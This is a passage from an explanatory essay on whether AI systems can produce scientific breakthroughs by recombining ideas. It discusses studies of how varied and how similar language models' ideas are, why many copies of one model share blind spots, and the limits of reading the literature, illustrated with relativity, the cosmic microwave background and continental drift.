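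The evidence that Bazzichi and colleagues review is mixed. Hao and others (2026) studied papers from 1980 to 2025 and found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the volume of topics studied shrank by 4.6 per cent. But Hill and Stein found that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, drew basic research towards proteins with previously unknown structures.

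### Whether AI systems spread out or crowd together

Artiles and colleagues also measured how varied AI systems' suggestions are. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 300 promising combinations each from their list of blocks, then calculated the effective number of distinct ideas, which is 1 if all 300 are identical and 300 if they have nothing in common.

| Source of 300 combinations | Effective number of distinct ideas |
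|---|---|
| Claude, 300 separate requests | 57 |
| Gemini, 300 separate requests | 97 |
| Gemini, all 300 in one request | 183 |
| Claude, all 300 in one request | 198 |
| Artiles and colleagues' method | 225 |
| Random choice | 250 |

The two companies' models also proposed some of the same combinations. With separate requests, about 5 per cent of all the distinct combinations proposed, at most 28, came from both models. Two random draws of 300 from 3.35 million possibilities would have about a 3 per cent chance of sharing even one.

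Crowding continued when the systems did research. The group put ten ideas from each source through an automated process that refined each idea, ran small experiments and wrote a report. Two of Claude's ten ideas concerned interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, but eight of its ten reports did. With so few ideas, the size of the shift means little, though its direction fits the other results.

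Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues studied invention more directly in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*. They gave 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 from September 2026, pairs of unrelated things. In one task, a model had to find an analogy and use it to invent something. Given a blue whale and a mattress, one model reasoned that a vacuum cleaner removes dust mites from a mattress and proposed a drone that removes barnacles from a whale. In another task, the models had to blend the two things into a new concept.

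The group counted two inventions as near-identical if at least two of their descriptive properties matched closely in meaning. Asked to blend opera with documentary film, a Claude model proposed a "testimony opera" and a Gemini model a "docu-opera". Both included archival footage and melodies taken from recorded speech. Of 2,070 inventions, 412 (20 per cent) had a near-identical counterpart from another model. The share depended heavily on the task, at 37 per cent for blends and under 3 per cent for analogies.

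Models from the same company matched 9.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent for models from different companies. OpenAI's models were an exception, matching one another slightly less often than they matched other companies' models. These figures cover only AI systems, so they cannot show whether 35 people would have matched less often.

The same models found a valid basis for a blend 43 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for 75 people recruited online. The participants were not scientists, and language models judged the answers, so this is weak evidence of how AI compares with researchers. A more useful result is that once a model had found an abstraction that fitted both things, it described a coherent blend 97 per cent of the time. The hard part was finding the abstraction, as it may have been with energy conservation.

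*The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) suggests that crowding could eventually help. If AI systems describe every field in the same standard language, researchers can more easily understand and borrow from other fields. An Alzheimer's researcher might notice, for example, that a candidate drug shares a part with a cancer drug. The paper predicts that diversity will fall at first and that new combinations will multiply later, but only if people select and rework what the systems produce. Nobody has yet tested this proposal.

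### Many copies, few independent finders

Thousands of copies of one model fail on the same problems, as do teams that rely on the same model, so they are not equivalent to thousands of researchers. Suppose a model has no chance of solving four problems out of five, and solves each of the rest in 5 per cent of its runs. Averaged over all problems, a single run succeeds 1 per cent of the time.

If a hundred independent searchers each had a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, at least one would succeed 63 per cent of the time. A hundred runs of this model would succeed only 20 per cent of the time, and a thousand runs would do no better. Dividing the hundred runs among five models with unrelated blind spots would raise the chance to 50 per cent.

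Real models' blind spots are related, since companies train them on much of the same text. Guilbeault and colleagues also cite evidence that independently built models represent concepts more similarly as they grow. But their blind spots still differ somewhat. In the blending task, most of the leading models failed on photosynthesis and bread, but for each pair of subjects, at least one model found a valid abstraction.

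The best defense of using copies is that a company can assign each of a thousand copies a different approach, whereas nobody could have divided the problems of 1665 among Newton, Huygens and Gregory. Claude's ideas were more than three times as varied when the model could see all its earlier suggestions. Coordinated copies would waste less effort than independent people do, but they would still share any blind spot in the list of assignments.

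### One idea space, or a break with it

Guilbeault and colleagues think that the way ideas are arranged leads different people to the same ideas. They describe Newton and Leibniz as reaching calculus by separate paths through shared problems. In an experiment they cite, large groups that had no contact with one another invented categories for unfamiliar things, and the groups arrived at very similar categories even though individuals differed widely. They also cite Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2026), who mapped papers by their citations and found "twins", papers that seem to have changed the same area at the same time.

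If this is right, AI systems should arrive at the same breakthroughs as people, because the arrangement of ideas would lead any competent searcher to them. But the evidence covers only people who made the discoveries. Barrow and Huygens worked on the same problems and did not reach calculus. The twin discoveries come from a map that uses later citations, so it identifies them in hindsight and does not forecast them. Guilbeault and colleagues attribute the matching categories to weak biases that people share and that conversation amplifies. If so, the convergence depends partly on human minds, and an AI system with different biases might converge on something different.

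They anticipate some of this. They hold that AI systems are not best understood as humanlike minds, and they leave open whether the conceptual leaps that current systems fail to make will matter. They also expect forecasting to get harder as AI systems write more of the culture that the forecasts describe.

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, doubts that recombination leads to conceptual revolutions at all. He acknowledges AI's achievements, citing the unit distance result and the computer scientist Donald Knuth's account of how Claude Opus 4.6 solved in a few hours a problem that had occupied Knuth for several weeks. But he argues that special relativity required Einstein to abandon the existing framework instead of rearranging it, and that language models can only recombine what they have learned. He proposes testing whether an AI system given everything known up to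 1905 can discover special relativity.

Special relativity supports his case less than it seems to. Einstein started from the principles that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving steadily and that light has the same speed however its source moves. If a train moves at 60 per cent of the speed of light, and light travels from a mirror on its floor to one four metres above, a passenger sees the light travel four metres. For someone on the platform, the upper mirror moves three metres sideways in the meantime, so the light travels five metres along a slant. Both must find the same speed for light, so the trip takes 5/4 as long by the platform's clocks as by the train's.

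The mathematics is Pythagoras's theorem. The hard part was accepting that there is no single time for everyone, but doubts about this were already in print. Newton had stated the assumption of absolute time in 1687, and the physicist Ernst Mach had attacked it in 1883. Henri Poincaré had questioned in 1898 what it means for distant events to happen at the same time, and Hendrik Lorentz had published most of the equations by 1904. A machine can also abandon assumptions systematically, by removing each premise on a list in turn, keeping the rest, and working out what follows. Jeannot's doubt is more persuasive for revolutions that depended on dropping an assumption nobody had written down.

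His test is partly feasible, since researchers have begun to train language models only on text from the past. But the prompt matters as much as the training text. A prompt that mentions clocks and light would give away most of the answer, while a request for any important new idea might produce thousands of proposals, with relativity among them. Failure would also be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1905 than today's models are trained on.

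### Ingredients that are not in the text

Jeannot observes that doctoral supervisors pass on, along with information, a sense of which questions are worth asking and when to trust a result, which nobody can fully write down. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that publications also leave out private reading, unpublished projects and failed attempts.

Unpublished failures are a serious problem for any system that looks for gaps in the literature. A combination may be absent because nobody thought of it or because several people tried it and gave up. If researchers had already tried and abandoned nine out of ten of the sensible-looking missing combinations, a perfect list of gaps would consist mostly of dead ends, and reading would not reveal which ones they were.

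The discovery of the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe, shows the limits of reading without this kind of knowledge. Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted the radiation in 1948. In 1961 an engineer at Bell Laboratories reported that a sensitive antenna picked up about three degrees more heat than he could account for. In 1964 two Soviet physicists, Andrei Doroshkevich and Igor Novikov, connected the prediction with his paper, but they apparently misread his figures and took them as evidence against the radiation. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson used the same antenna, spent about a year ruling out other sources of the excess, and announced it in 1965. They did not know of the prediction until a group at Princeton explained what they had found.

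Two readers in Moscow thus had both halves of the discovery. Familiarity with the antenna would probably have saved them from the mistake, but a more careful reading might have too. Unwritten knowledge helped with this discovery but was perhaps not necessary. Somebody still had to build the antenna, because the measurement could not have been found in the literature of 1948.

People can also write down more than they do now. Guilbeault and colleagues describe work on smell, which is hard to put into words. Models were better at predicting how things smell when researchers gave them the chemical composition of molecules. Records of failed experiments might help in the same way, but scientists would have to keep and publish them.

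### Choosing among too many combinations

Reading more widely makes it harder to pick out the good combinations, because each new idea adds combinations faster than it adds ways to judge them. Artiles and colleagues had ten raters with postgraduate degrees in machine learning or computer science compare ideas from four sources without knowing the source of each. Ideas from their method and from Claude both averaged 4.03 for quality, compared with 3.75 for random combinations and 3.68 for Gemini's ideas. Claude had written up all the ideas, and a fluent description seems to make almost any combination sound reasonable.

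Testing the ideas in small experiments made the differences between them clearer. A GPT-5.5 judge then ranked the reports on random combinations at the 30th percentile on average, against the 63rd for Artiles and colleagues' method and the 57th for Claude. The judge is imperfect, but so are human experts, who agreed with one another only 58 per cent of the time when comparing the same two reports, against 50 per cent expected by chance.

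A weak judge is nearly useless when good ideas are rare. Suppose one combination in a million is a breakthrough, and a judge approves 90 per cent of breakthroughs and 1 per cent of everything else. Out of a million combinations, the judge will probably approve the breakthrough, along with about 10,000 duds. Requiring approval from three judges who make mistakes independently would leave about one dud and keep the breakthrough 73 per cent of the time. Three copies of the same judge would make the same mistakes, so about 10,000 duds would remain.

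Jeannot argues that science catches errors because the people who check a result have different equipment, training and incentives from those who produced it. If the same underlying models propose, test and review an idea, a mistake at the first stage can pass through all the others.

Mathematics largely avoids this problem because a program that checks formal proofs does not share the errors of the model that wrote them. No program could have checked the case for natural selection in that way. Formal checking is probably one reason so many of the 2026 results were in mathematics. The evidence on hint length is consistent with this, because a hint that names the right construction leaves the model with far fewer choices to make.

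### Pursuing what the field believes false

Artiles and colleagues' method looks for ideas that nobody is in a position to propose. But some breakthroughs were ideas that the field already knew and thought wrong. A coherence score would not help with these, since it rewards combinations that resemble existing papers.

Ghafouri describes how training adds to the difficulty. Language models learn to predict the next word, so they favour common sequences over rare ones. Companies then adjust the models using human ratings, which rewards answers near the middle of what raters prefer. A system trained this way on a community's writing would be more likely to inherit the biases that lead whole communities to miss promising directions than to be free of them, unless somebody told it to do otherwise. Jeannot, however, credits AI systems with freedom from these biases.

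The best reply to this objection is that somebody can tell an AI system to work on ideas that its field rejects. A scientist who spends five years on such an idea risks a career, which an AI system does not. Suppose that one in a hundred rejected ideas is right, and that each attempt costs about $300, the rough cost of one DeepMind project in mathematics. A hundred attempts would cost $30,000 and would include at least one correct idea 63 per cent of the time. The system would also have to recognise the correct idea and establish that it was right, as the model did in the unit distance problem.

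Ideas are much harder to test when the test requires evidence from the world. Jeannot lists plate tectonics among the great conceptual leaps. Its forerunner, continental drift, came partly from the literature. In 1911 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, came across a paper listing identical fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. He combined this with the matching coastlines and rock formations, and in 1912 he proposed that the continents had once been joined. Most geologists rejected the idea for about half a century, partly because he could not convincingly explain what force moved the continents.

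A well-read machine could have proposed continental drift in 1911, as Wegener did, and somebody could have instructed it to keep treating the theory as true through the 1930s. But it could not have persuaded geologists by reading more. Magnetic evidence from the sea floor persuaded most of them. Bands of rock on either side of the mid-ocean ridges record reversals of the Earth's magnetic field in matching order, and ships only began towing the instruments that mapped these bands in detail in the 1950s.
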